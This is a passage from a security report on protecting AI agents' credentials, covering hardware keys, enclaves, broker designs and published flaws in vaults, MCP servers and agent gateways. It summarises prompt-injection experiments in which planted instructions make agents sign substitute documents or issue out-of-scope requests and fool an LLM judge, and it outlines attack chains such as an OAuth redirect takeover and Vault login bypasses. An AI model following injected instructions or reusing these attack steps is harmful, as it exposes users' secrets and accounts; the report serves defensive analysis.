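A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that generates a private key and signs data with it but never releases it. Many computers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip that does the same. An intruder in a broker that keeps its keys in such hardware could use them during the break-in but could not copy them.

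Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested how much this helps against prompt injection. They asked agents based on three language models to sign documents, and planted instructions to sign a different one. They ran most of the tests on software that imitates an HSM, which should matter little because the attacks did not target the device. With the key protected but all other checks off, 16 of 72 substitution attacks (22.2%) got a signature, because an HSM cannot check which document the user wanted to sign.

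None of the 144 attacks succeeded when all the checks were on. The decisive check against document substitution requires the user to register a digital fingerprint of the exact document before the agent starts, and the system refuses to sign anything else. If nobody knows the document in advance, the request goes to a person.

Sambrook and Sovio also used a second language model to judge whether each request matched the user's intention. When the user asked an agent to sign whatever in an inbox needed signing, the judge approved all 264 requests, and only the rule requiring a person's approval stopped the attacks. When the user named a document, the judge caught substitutes with unrelated names, but a plausible file name fooled it in all 60 trials. Attackers could easily fool a broker that relied on such a judge to spot misuse.

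Non-exportable keys work only where the agent proves its identity by signing something, as with the SSH keys that programs use to log in to servers. A Slack token or an ordinary API key has to leave the device because the service requires the secret itself. Hartman calls for an HSM-backed vault, but the master secrets still pass through the broker's memory when it uses them.

Where hardware keys do work, they shorten recovery. If 50 of the company's 200 master secrets were non-exportable keys, three people could replace the other 150 in 12.5 hours. They would also have to find and cancel whatever the intruder had signed.

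### Threshold signing

In threshold signing, several parties each hold a share of a private key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce a signature, without ever assembling the whole key. According to the project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the key stays secret as long as attackers control no more than a set number of the parties, so no single operator is a critical point of failure.

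Suppose five parties hold shares, any three can sign, and attackers have an independent 1% chance of breaking into each party in a given year. The chance that they capture at least three that year is about one in 100,000. If a common cause has a 0.2% chance of breaking all five, it is about 200 times as likely as three separate break-ins, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from what the parties share.

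Dauterman and colleagues found this weakness in companies that keep cryptocurrency for customers. Many of these companies split a signing key among several HSMs, but in the cases the researchers surveyed, one company set up and maintained all the devices, and customers could not check that it had done so honestly.

A broker would also need each party to check requests independently. If all five sign whatever one policy service has approved, an attacker who takes over that service can get signatures without stealing any shares. Threshold signing has the same limit as an HSM. A broker could store a Slack token in shares but would ordinarily have to reassemble it to send it to Slack.

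Standards for threshold schemes are at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published its first call for researchers to submit designs as reference material. Some secrets managers already split a key among several people, but only to unlock the store at startup, after which the running software has the whole key.

### Enclaves

An enclave is an isolated area of a processor that the machine's operating system can't read. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running inside, and a client can check it before sending data. In principle, a broker in an enclave could keep its secrets from an intruder with root access and from the cloud provider's staff.

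*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system called AEGIS, which prevents the operator of an LLM router from reading or altering the traffic. An LLM router forwards agents' requests to model providers and adds its own provider keys, much like a proxy-design broker. The part of AEGIS that handles requests and replies runs in an enclave, has 851 lines of code and adds about six milliseconds per request.

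However, AEGIS does little to protect the provider keys. The ordinary host machine still stores them, chooses which account to use, and passes the right key to the enclave, so an intruder on the host could take all of them. This design is reasonable for AEGIS, which protects customers from a dishonest operator, but a credential broker needs its secret storage and policy checks inside the enclave too.

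That means more code for clients to trust. Xie and colleagues write that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity," so somebody still has to read the code and decide whether it is safe. They kept their own code small partly for this reason. When they planted ten flaws in it, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. A complete broker would be harder to audit. Even a perfect enclave would carry out a hijacked agent's permitted requests and apply any changes a dishonest administrator made to the rules.

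The hardware can fail as well. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret can forge a report that a machine is running up-to-date, secure firmware. The attack requires full control of the host machine, but enclaves are supposed to stop attackers who have that control.

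*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to this technology, notes that a patch fixed the flaw the attack starts from. Shen and Qin argue that someone who controls the machine can go back to older firmware, extract the secret there, and use it to forge reports for newer versions. AMD replied that it saw no need for further action because the attack depends on a flaw that was already public.

The secret is different in every chip, so one successful attack does not directly expose every machine. But if a company's vault releases secrets to any machine with a valid AMD report, an attacker can forge that report with a single compromised chip. If all ten of the company's brokers run on the same type of processor, the same method may work against each of them. Dauterman and colleagues recommend mixing types of secure hardware for this reason, though few manufacturers make it.

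Physical attacks are a separate problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that an attack using a device on the memory connection also works on newer Intel server processors. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its enclaves are not designed to stop such attacks. A company that puts its broker in a cloud provider's enclave therefore still has to trust whoever can open the server.

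Companies also have to assemble most of this themselves. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys six enclave technologies and finds that several components seem ready for limited use, but no widely established framework combines them into a complete system for agents.

### Keys in the agent's own hardware

The most thorough way to divide a broker's power is to have no central store. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) proposes a design that adapts passkeys, the hardware-held keys that people use to log in to websites without a password.

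1. A background program, separate from the agent, creates a key pair for each service the agent will use. The private key stays in the machine's secure hardware, and the service stores the public key.
2. A person uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services and actions the agent may use and when its permission ends.
3. When the agent wants to call a service, the software that launched it identifies the service from the live connection. The language model can't supply a false address.
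4. The background program checks the mandate and signs. For high-risk actions, it first asks the person to approve that specific action on their phone or computer.
5. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived, sender-constrained token.

The example company would then have 5,000 keys, each valid for one agent at one service, and no store of 200 master secrets to steal. If an attacker hijacked an agent, the company could cancel that agent's five keys without affecting any other agent. Until it did, the attacker could still misuse whatever access the mandate allows.

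Services can also set a minimum level of protection for the keys. Ganesan defines four levels, from keys in ordinary software to keys in an enclave that also isolates the agent. A laptop with a TPM would typically reach the second-highest level. A service could require that level and a person's approval before an agent publishes software.

Some central power remains. Ganesan's threat model excludes attackers who control the company's login system and attackers with administrator rights on the agent's machine, who could get around the check on which program is requesting a signature. The login system can decide which services agents may reach, so it could be a common cause of loss across the whole fleet. The hardware makers' attestation keys are another common cause, and so is the background program if all 1,000 machines get it from the same source.

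Ganesan has not yet built a full version, which would need services to cooperate. For services that don't, the background program can get old-style tokens through a broker, though it records those actions at one of the two lowest levels of protection. There may be many such services. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, in which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. If half of the example company's 200 secrets became hardware keys, the broker would still hold the other 100. The expected number of secrets stolen from it would fall from two a year to one, but the chance of losing everything it held would still be 1%.

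The need to cancel permissions can also bring back a central service. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose signed tokens that services can check offline, while each agent's keys stay in a separate protected module. They acknowledge that if services only check tokens offline, canceling one early is extremely hard or impossible. They prefer that services ask a validation service whether a token is still valid, and they accept the extra delay. An attacker who took over that validation service could not sign anything on an agent's behalf, but could report canceled tokens as valid, or shut the service down and stop every agent that depends on it.

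## What tests and field measurements show a broker prevents

In controlled tests, brokers have kept secrets away from agents and refused requests that their rules did not cover. These results support the part of the loss model in which an attacker hijacks an agent, but not the part in which an attacker breaks into the broker, because the researchers assumed that the broker was secure. Field measurements cover the alternative to a central broker, in which companies leave keys on many machines and in many files. They show that leaked keys often keep working for years, but also that some badly protected servers are small brokers themselves.

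### Keeping the secret from the agent

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran test code in the isolated environment, or sandbox, that their company Corvic provides for agents' programs. Corvic's broker has a proxy design. The code could use a GitHub token in one run and a key for FRED, an economic-data service, in the other. They set the expected result of each check in advance.

In the GitHub run, the code called GitHub without supplying a credential, and GitHub responded as it would to a logged-in user. This check was necessary because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing. Over the two runs, the code searched 20 environment variables, 12 places where programs often keep credentials, and one of its own requests before the request left the sandbox, and found no secrets. It also called three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and none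 returned a token. OpenAI's API, which needs a different key, rejected the code's call because it carried no key.

All 16 security checks gave the expected result, although the misconfigured FRED connection never worked. Kenney and colleagues scored that failure separately, which seems fair, but a company with 200 secrets to configure should expect a few similar failures.

The echo checks leave some cases untested. Infisical's demonstration with Postman Echo returned the real credential because Postman Echo was the permitted destination. In Corvic's test, the permitted destinations were GitHub and FRED, so the broker was not set up to send a token to an echo service. Kenney and colleagues say they did not test a permitted destination that an attacker had taken over or one that redirects requests elsewhere.

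They also list what they did not verify:

- encryption and key management, and how the vault stores tokens
- the separation between customers
- administrators' access
- the completeness of the audit log
- deletion, and how quickly the vault rotates secrets

Most of these determine what an intruder or dishonest insider could do at the broker, and sandbox tests can't check them.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault, multiplying their own subjective ratings of likelihood and impact. They estimate that the vault lowers the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, and for hidden instructions from 25 to 12. The score for a connection with more permissions than it needs falls only from 20 to 15, because a token that can delete a repository can still do so when the broker sends it. Since the team works for the vendor, its low estimate of this benefit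 is more convincing than its high estimates of the others.

Jin and other university researchers built a working prototype of CapSeal and compared it with two setups that gave the agent direct access to the secret. When a scripted prompt tried to make the agent reveal an API key, both of the other setups leaked it every time and CapSeal never did. None of the three leaked an SSH key.

The test of misuse was also inconclusive. Prompts told the agent to send a credential to the wrong address or run a forbidden command. None of these attempts succeeded with CapSeal, but none succeeded with the other two setups either. Each setup's confidence interval was 0 to 3.7%, which is consistent with no successes in about 100 trials. The experiment is therefore good evidence that CapSeal stops an agent from revealing an API key, but it provides no evidence that CapSeal prevents the agent from misusing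 one.

*Caging the Agents* describes a sidecar, a helper program that runs in its own container next to each agent. The sidecar is a small proxy-design broker that also limits where requests can go. The paper's measured results come from an earlier setup without it. An audit of nine agents in that setup found exposed keys, and the company fixed all four serious problems the same day by removing keys from files and tightening file permissions. The sidecar was part of the system the company was moving to. The paper gives no before-and-after figures for it, so the claim that it "eliminates the entire class" of exposed credentials is based only on its design.

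The audit also concentrated access in the auditor, an AI agent that could log in to all nine machines, which made it the most valuable target in the fleet.

### How far a hijacked agent gets

A broker that hides a credential from an agent still has to limit what the agent can do with it. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tested such limits for agents that delegate part of their work to sub-agents. Their broker, about 160 lines of Python, gives the first agent a signed token that lists what the user has allowed. When that agent delegates a task, the broker issues a narrower token that works only for the sub-agent. The broker checks the token again at every action.

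The test used a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource, and 2,000 randomly generated delegations. It involved no language model, and Dantuluri and Sundi assumed that an attacker fully controlled the sub-agent. When the agents shared one broad bearer token, the sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions. With the broker, it could reach exactly the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5.

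The size of that difference comes mostly from the setup. The broad token allowed every action by definition, so an environment with 81,000 actions would have made the broker look ten times better. Dantuluri and Sundi say the ratio matters less than the fact that a sub-agent's reach under the broker doesn't grow with the environment. This limit follows from the design, and the test confirms that the code implements it.

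The broad token is a realistic baseline for a developer who accepts the defaults. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three frameworks had built-in limits on what a hijacked agent could do with its tools. A company that already gives each agent narrow credentials would gain less from the broker.

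In testing, the broker rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens it was sent. The broker signs each token with a code computed from the token's contents and a secret key. Guessing such a code is practically impossible, so the test mainly checks for programming errors. Another 11 attacks failed, including attempts to remove a restriction from a token and to use an expired one.

All of these protections depend on the broker's key staying secret. The same key makes and checks the tokens, so anyone who stole it could make a valid token for any of the 8,100 actions. Suppose that attackers hijack 1% of 1,000 sub-agents each year and have a 1% chance of stealing the key. The ten hijacks would expose about 15 actions, counting repeats, and the risk to the key would add an expected 0.01 × 8,100 = 81. The total would be 96, compared with 81,000 without the broker, but about 84% of it would come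 from the risk to the broker's key.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not released the test broker, so nobody else can rerun the experiment.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) used real language models, but only five small ones. Each of 128 scenarios gave the model a task involving files, a calendar, email or payments, and placed a malicious instruction in something it had to read. For example, a model asked to summarize a file might find an instruction to delete it.

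The model generated its next request once. The test program then sent that request to the service with a broad token and with three versions of a scoped token, which covers only the actions and resources the task needs. It reset the service each time. Any difference in the outcome therefore came from the token, not from a change in the model's request.

| Model | Requests outside the task's permissions | Carried out with a broad token | Carried out with any scoped token |
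|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 0 |

Each model made nearly 1,300 valid decisions. The share that did harm with a broad token ranged from 8.9% for Qwen3 to 37.8% for Llama 3.1. Larger and newer models may do better or worse.

The zeros in the last column are less informative. Hagverdiyev counts a request as harmful only if it falls outside the task's permissions and the service carries it out. A scoped token makes the service refuse every such request, so the count had to be zero if the code worked. If a hidden instruction changes the text of an email that the agent is allowed to send, the request stays within the permissions and counts as safe. The experiment therefore can't be used to set the loss model's value for w, the harm from misuse through the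 broker compared with outright theft.

The scoped tokens did not block legitimate work, since the service refused no permitted request. But Hagverdiyev supplied the right permissions for every task, which a company would have to do for all its agents. In a smaller run on AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for attacks on agents, the attack succeeded in 11 of 24 attempts with a broad token and in none of 24 with a scoped one. The agents completed the user's task in only five of the attempts with the broad token and six with the scoped one.

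One of the three scoped versions was sender-constrained, and another used a separate program to check each request against a policy. Neither did better than the plain version in the main experiment, where the attacks used planted instructions, not stolen tokens. In a separate check, the sender-constrained version rejected a stolen token sent without its private key.

### When the broker is the target

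None of these experiments tested an attacker who controlled the broker. Dantuluri and Sundi exclude compromise of the infrastructure, Hagverdiyev assumes an honest service, and Jin and colleagues exclude attackers with root access. Any security test has to treat some component as trusted, but here that component holds all the secrets.

*SecureClaw* (2026) lets an agent work with references to sensitive data instead of the data itself. According to its analysis, the design's main protections hold even if an attacker controls the software running the agent. If the attacker controls the store behind the references, the data is no longer confidential. The component that carries out approved actions may also expose data, because it has to turn the references back into the original data.

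*AID-Guard* (2026) also acknowledges that an attacker who takes over its gateway or permission store defeats the protection that component provides. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) assumes that the broker runs in a secure environment and its signing key is intact. These admissions show what each design depends on, but not how hard a takeover would be.

Researchers have attacked real services that hold tokens, though without taking over the services. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, studied platforms that connect a user's accounts at many online services and host apps from outside developers. They found flaws in how the platforms link accounts and worked with the vendors to fix them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Future*, extended this work to companies that manage OAuth connections for agent developers. One of their attacks is session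 fixation, in which an attacker starts a login and gets the victim to finish it. Arcade, which sells such a service, says it now checks that the same user starts and finishes the connection.

*Decoupled-IFTTT* (2017), an older design, treated the token holder as the attacker. The token holder was IFTTT, a service that runs users' rules for connecting online services and devices. Users signed in once for each connected service, and IFTTT received a token with enough permissions for every kind of rule it supported. The researchers assumed that a compromised IFTTT could leak these tokens and attempt any action, such as saving malware to someone's Dropbox. They aimed to prevent arbitrary misuse without asking users for more approvals.

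No published test of a broker for AI agents seems to measure what happens when an attacker takes over the broker. A tester could take over a working broker's credential delivery point and record how many master secrets it exposes, how fast, and whether anyone notices. The results would be more useful to a company choosing a broker than those of another test using 200,000 forged tokens.

### Leaked secrets that keep working

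GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding and managing secrets, scans public code on GitHub for keys and passwords. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), more than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. A year earlier, nearly 70% still worked, so fewer than one in ten of those stopped working during 2025.

The finding that 64% of secrets last four years covers only those that GitGuardian could test automatically and that still worked when it first checked, so it can't be applied to all leaked secrets. Keys that their owners canceled within minutes may be missing from the sample. Public code also includes hobby projects, and GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets give access to little of value.

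*Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives GitGuardian's explanation for the delay and also promotes the company's products. A security engineer who finds a leaked key often can't tell which programs revoking it would break, and the developers who might know are busy with other work. This explanation is plausible, and a broker should help because it records which agents use each secret. But GitGuardian did not compare companies with and without brokers, and somebody still has to decide to replace the secret.

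Brokers also don't remove the copies people make of credentials. GitGuardian reports that 28% of the internal company leaks it recorded in 2025 were only outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, and 4% were both there and in code. It suspects that many companies keep secrets in a vault while their staff paste the same secrets into chat.

GitGuardian has better evidence on how many secrets one machine holds. It analyzed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. That is almost five different secrets per machine, or more if some machines shared secrets, so the loss model's assumption of five per agent seems plausible. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than 100. However, 59% of the machines were servers that build and test software, which may hold different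 secrets from machines that run agents.

On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files and the output of earlier builds. A company that moves a key into a broker therefore has to delete every copy or replace the key. Otherwise a hijacked agent may still find a working copy.

Leak rates can also fall without a broker. GitGuardian found 31 secrets per 1,000 public code changes that developers made with Claude Code's help in August 2025, about 2.4 times the rate for people working alone. By December the rate had fallen to 13, about the same as for people working alone. GitGuardian thinks better models or better working habits around them may explain the drop.

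### MCP servers

GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in Model Context Protocol (MCP) configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them. It partly blames the setup guides for popular MCP servers, some of which show users how to put a key directly in the file.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, and a remote one does so over a network. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidate servers. They sent each one an opening MCP message, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. They checked 100 of these by hand, and only one was not a real MCP server.

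Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Another 29% relied on a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Ganesan cites figures that show far fewer servers using OAuth, but those figures come from published code, not from servers running on the public internet.

The 40.55% is less alarming than it sounds, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database, left open by mistake, with more than 5,000 records that included names, phone numbers and home or office addresses. The search engines also can't reach private networks, where companies may keep many of their servers.

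Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. The most common, on 114 servers, allows this attack:

1. The attacker registers a new program with the server and gives the attacker's own website as the address for login results.
2. The attacker sends a victim a login link for that program.
3. The victim approves the login, and the server sends a one-time code to the attacker's website.
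4. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the server as the victim.

The researchers stopped before taking over any real user's account. Their reports led to nine entries in CVE, the public catalog of security flaws.

The 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study and are not a random sample. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that let new programs register automatically, the feature the most common flaw depends on. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which were probably among the better protected. The finding that every tested server had a flaw therefore can't be extended to MCP servers in general.

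These measurements also cover some brokers, because 81 of the 119 servers connect to another service on the user's behalf and so act as small credential brokers themselves. An MCP server for Notion, for example, obtains a Notion token for each user and uses it when that user's agent makes a request. All 81 of these servers had at least one flaw, and 18 of the 119 had a flaw in how they connected their own login to the other service's.

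Some MCP servers store an authorization once and then reuse it for any caller without checking whose agent is calling, so an agent with no credentials of its own can act with the access of whoever logged in before it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Zhou et al., 2026) describes this practice as common and presents a tool for finding servers that do it.

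## Flaws that researchers found in vaults and token services

Researchers have also found flaws in established products that a company might build a broker on. In most cases the encryption worked, but the software misidentified the sender of a request or got that sender's permissions wrong.

The affected versions show how long each flaw was exploitable, but not how often attackers exploited it. An attacker who found a flaw before the researchers did would have had good reason to keep it secret. The number of known flaws is also a poor measure of risk because it depends on how hard people look, and a vault with none may simply not have been examined.

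### HashiCorp Vault

In August 2025, Cyata, an Israeli startup that sells identity controls for AI agents, published 14 flaws under the name Vault Fault. Nine were in HashiCorp Vault and five in Conjur, a secrets manager from CyberArk. Cyata calls all 14 high-severity on its campaign page, but only six of the scores listed there reach 7 out of 10, the threshold for high severity, and the lowest is 3.7.

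Cyata's researchers found the Vault flaws by reading its source code for several weeks. Many of the flaws weakened the login. For example, Vault locks an account after too many wrong passwords, but it counted attempts separately for each variant spelling of a username. Most company directories ignore differences in capitals and spacing, so an attacker could vary them to get more guesses at the same account. Cyata calculates that this allowed about 10 billion guesses at one account's password in a single lockout period. Other flaws let an attacker learn which usernames existed, reuse one-time codes or, in one configuration, skip the code.

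Three further flaws, used together, could let an attacker take over the whole server. One was in the login process for machines that use a certificate the company has registered. Vault checked that the machine held the matching private key, but not that the name on the certificate was the registered one. A machine with a valid key could therefore claim another machine's name and get the permissions attached to it. Cyata says the flaw dates back more than eight years and was a complete login bypass for the first seven.

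An attacker who became an administrator this way could then gain full control of Vault by assigning its root policy under a variant of the policy's name. Vault forbids administrators to assign that policy to anyone, but the code that enforced the ban recognized only the exact name, while the code that applied policies also accepted variants.

Vault also lets a privileged operator choose where to write its audit log. Cyata found that the operator could choose the folder that holds Vault's add-on programs, then make Vault run the log as one of them. An attacker could use this to run their own programs on the Vault server. Cyata says the flaw was nine years old and the first published case of such remote code execution in Vault. The attacker could then delete one file to make every secret unreadable, even to administrators, and demand a ransom. A company with a backup of that file could presumably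 recover. In Vault's paid edition, the attacker could also send requests that never appeared in the audit log.

HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-14* (2025) reports that exploiting the code-execution flaw required a privileged operator who could change the audit settings, on a server with an add-on folder configured. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6000* rates the flaw Important instead of Critical for that reason. The rating seems fair for the flaw on its own, since such an operator already has a lot of power.

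The certificate flaw matters more to a company with many agents, because an attacker needed only one machine's key to exploit it. If a company had registered individual certificates in Vault and attached an administrator's permissions to a machine name, an attacker with one agent's key could have claimed that name and used the other two flaws to take every secret.

### Conjur and Amazon's token service

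A program running on Amazon's cloud can log in to a vault without a stored password. The program signs a request that asks STS, Amazon's token service, to identify the signer, and gives the request to the vault. The vault sends it to STS and reads the program's identity from the reply. This is safe only if the vault contacts the real STS, sends the right request and reads the reply correctly.

Conjur built the STS server's address partly from text in the caller's request and did not check that text properly. Cyata used this flaw to direct Conjur to Cyata's own server, which returned a forged identity that Conjur accepted.

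Cyata's researchers then exploited several places where Conjur did not check what kind of object a name referred to. They logged in as a policy, which is a set of rules and should never be able to log in. Because the policy owned a group, they could create new objects with names of their choice. Conjur eventually treated one of these objects as a template and ran the code they had stored in it, which gave them control of the server. They needed no password, token or Amazon account. The attack required only that the company had switched on Amazon login as CyberArk's documentation described.

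Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, said in Computer Weekly's *Black Hat USA* (2025) that in some cases a single request without a login had been enough to compromise a vault completely. But Cyata's own account of the Conjur attack describes a series of requests, and its attack on Vault required at least a valid key or password.

stack.watch's *Conjur IAM Authenticator Bypass* classifies the login flaw as "reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision" and lists it in versions of Conjur from 1.19.5. CyberArk's *Addressing recent vulnerabilities and our commitment to security* announced fixes for all five flaws on 15 July 2025, 53 days after Cyata's first report.

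Vault had a closely related flaw in the same login method. Wilhelm (2020), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, found that Vault always contacted the real STS but did not check which operation the caller's request specified or what format the reply was in. An attacker with an ordinary Amazon account could get STS to return text that contained a forged identity, and Vault would accept that identity as confirmed by Amazon. The attacker needed only the name of an Amazon role with access to the vault to fetch any secrets that role could read.

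Vault let the caller choose the request but fixed the address in its code. Wilhelm noted in 2020 that if the address had not been fixed, an attacker could have sent the request to their own server and returned a fake identity. Conjur fixed the request but let the caller influence the address, and five years later Cyata used this flaw to carry out the attack Wilhelm had described.

OSV's *CVE-2020-16250* (2020) lists the Vault flaw in versions from 0.7.1 onward, and HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2020-16* (2020) says it affected only customers who used this kind of Amazon login. HashiCorp's fix limited the request to the identity question and checked the reply more strictly. Wilhelm thought the method itself was error-prone because the vault's security depended on details of STS that Amazon could change at any time. Companies used it because Amazon offered no straightforward way for a program to prove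 its identity to services outside Amazon.

### Services that many customers share

A flaw in a shared cloud service can expose all of its customers at once, while a flaw in Vault or Conjur has to be exploited at one company after another. Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organizations, gives each customer a separate area called a tenant. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) described a way to cross from one tenant into any other.

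The method used actor tokens, undocumented credentials that Microsoft's services use to act for a user when they contact each other. An older directory service accepted these tokens without checking that they came from the tenant whose data the caller wanted. With a token from his own test tenant, Mollema could act as any user in another tenant, including its most powerful administrators. An attacker also needed the target's tenant ID, which is public, and a user's internal number, which could be guessed within hours.

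An attacker could have created new administrators, read the company's email and taken control of its Azure resources. If the example company's ten brokers all relied on Entra for administrator logins, this flaw could have given the attacker access to all ten consoles. Actor tokens last 24 hours, nobody can revoke them, and the customer's own access restrictions don't apply to them. Mollema thinks an attacker could have used guest accounts to move from tenant to tenant and, within minutes, gathered what was needed to compromise most of the world's tenants. He tested only the individual steps, in his own tenants.

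Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after his report. In its public notice, the company told customers only that they did not need to do anything, as SecurityWeek points out.

Azure API Connections, another Microsoft service, works much like a proxy-design broker. A customer connects a Slack or Salesforce account, a database, or an Azure vault, and a shared service keeps the token and uses it when the customer's programs make requests. In *Azure's Weakest Link*, Gulbrandsrud (2025) found a way to use other customers' connections.

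The shared service normally checks whether the caller may use a connection. But Azure's management system could also send it requests, with a token that worked for every customer's connections worldwide. The management system let the caller supply part of each request's address and did not confine the request to the caller's own connection. This made it a confused deputy like the Tymshare compiler, but with much wider authority. Gulbrandsrud used this flaw to read secrets from a vault in a different tenant. He needed the identifier of the target's connection, which is not secret and often appears in build logs.

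Microsoft had protections in place about a week after Gulbrandsrud's report and paid him $40,000. The fix rejects certain character sequences in the address, and he expects someone can get around it. A more lasting solution would be for the management system to use a token that works only for the caller's own connection.

An earlier flaw in Microsoft's Power Platform connectors illustrates how much such a service can expose. Zilberberg reports in *The Cross-Tenant Power Platform Connectors Vulnerability* that researchers at the security company NetSPI gained access to at least 1,300 secrets and certificates in more than 180 vaults. NetSPI says Microsoft fixed that flaw quickly too.

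Microsoft staff found another case in Azure Automation, which runs scheduled tasks for customers. *Microsoft Researcher Reveals How Three Chained Azure Flaws Enabled Cross-Tenant Identity Takeover* (Witts, 2026) reports that an attacker could have combined three flaws to steal the identities of other customers' tasks. One was a check that treated capital and small letters as different, much like the mistakes in Vault.

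Some systems concentrate privilege by design. Microsoft now lets developers create AI agents for many customers from one template, called a blueprint. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) shows that anyone who controls a blueprint can log in as every agent based on it, in every customer's tenant. Customers therefore depend on the agent's developer to protect the blueprint.

### Agent gateways in 2026

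Gateways for AI agents hold many of the same credentials as a broker, and some of the flaws that became public in 2026 were more basic. LiteLLM, whose compromise in March motivated Hartman's design, forwards requests to model providers and adds the provider's key. In April its developers disclosed a separate SQL injection flaw in the code that checks the caller's key. The code put the caller's input directly into a database query, so a caller without a valid key could add instructions to the query. The developers fixed the flaw in the standard way.

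Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, says the flaw exposed LiteLLM's master key, the keys it stores for model providers, and the keys it gives its own users. Dholakia and Jaffer, who run LiteLLM, are more cautious in *Security Update*, saying the effect depends on how a customer has set up the gateway and its database.

Clark's team at the security company Sysdig recorded the first attack 36 hours after the flaw appeared in GitHub's global database, and just over five days after the developers published it on their project page. The attacker went directly to the three tables with the most valuable secrets and knew how LiteLLM capitalizes a table's name. Clark saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen keys.

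Attackers did exploit a later LiteLLM flaw, in which the part of the gateway that connects agents to tools accepted keys that matched no real account. CyberExperts reports that on 2 September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have used.

CVE Reports' *GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp* (2026) describes a flaw in Obot's MCP gateway that let any logged-in user connect to any registered MCP server, regardless of the access rules. The gateway then used its stored credentials on that user's behalf. According to Corgea, the user's access was limited only by what those credentials could reach, and many of the servers offer tools that change data, such as employee records.

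A caller could skip the session check in Kuadrant's gateway by supplying a value that all callers shared. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kuadrant/Mcp-Gateway package* (2026), the program's source code contained a default for this value, so anyone could look it up. In mid-June 2026, GitLab still listed no fix. According to PolicyLayer, Microsoft's Azure MCP Server had no login check for a critical function.

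### Encryption and identity

A vault decrypts a secret for any caller it accepts, so encryption doesn't protect the secret if the vault accepts a caller by mistake. None of the attacks described so far involved breaking a cipher.

Better hardware would not have prevented most of these flaws either. A server running a flawed version of Vault would have passed enclave attestation throughout the nine years, and a hardware security module would still have used its keys for a caller with a forged identity.

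The workflow tool n8n, which companies use to connect AI models to databases, cloud accounts and other services, encrypts all its stored credentials with one key. GitGuardian found that n8n also derived the secret for signing login tokens from this key, but discarded half of the key's characters first. This makes the signing secret easier to guess if the key is short or memorable, but hardly matters if the key is long and random. An attacker with a leaked token can test guesses against it without contacting the server.

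GitGuardian found 31,793 n8n servers on the internet. Of these, 4,398 revealed an identifier derived from the encryption key, and 129 of the identifiers matched weak keys that people had already published on GitHub. Anyone who recovered such a key could forge logins for some users without their passwords. To read the stored credentials, an attacker would also need a copy of the database. Even in n8n, the weakness came from how people chose the key and how many purposes n8n used it for, not from the cipher itself.

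Other n8n flaws gave attackers a way to reach the key and the database. One, since fixed, let anyone who could edit workflows read files on the server. Another, nicknamed Ni8mare, required no login. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) explains that n8n did not check the type of content visitors sent to certain upload forms, which allowed them to read files. Only servers with such a form were vulnerable. The developers released a fix in November 2025, seven weeks before the flaw became public. The security company Cyera, which found the flaw, estimated in Infosecurity Magazine's *Maximum Severity “Ni8mare” Bug Lets Hackers Hijack n8n Servers* that 100,000 servers might be exposed, about three times as many as GitGuardian later counted.

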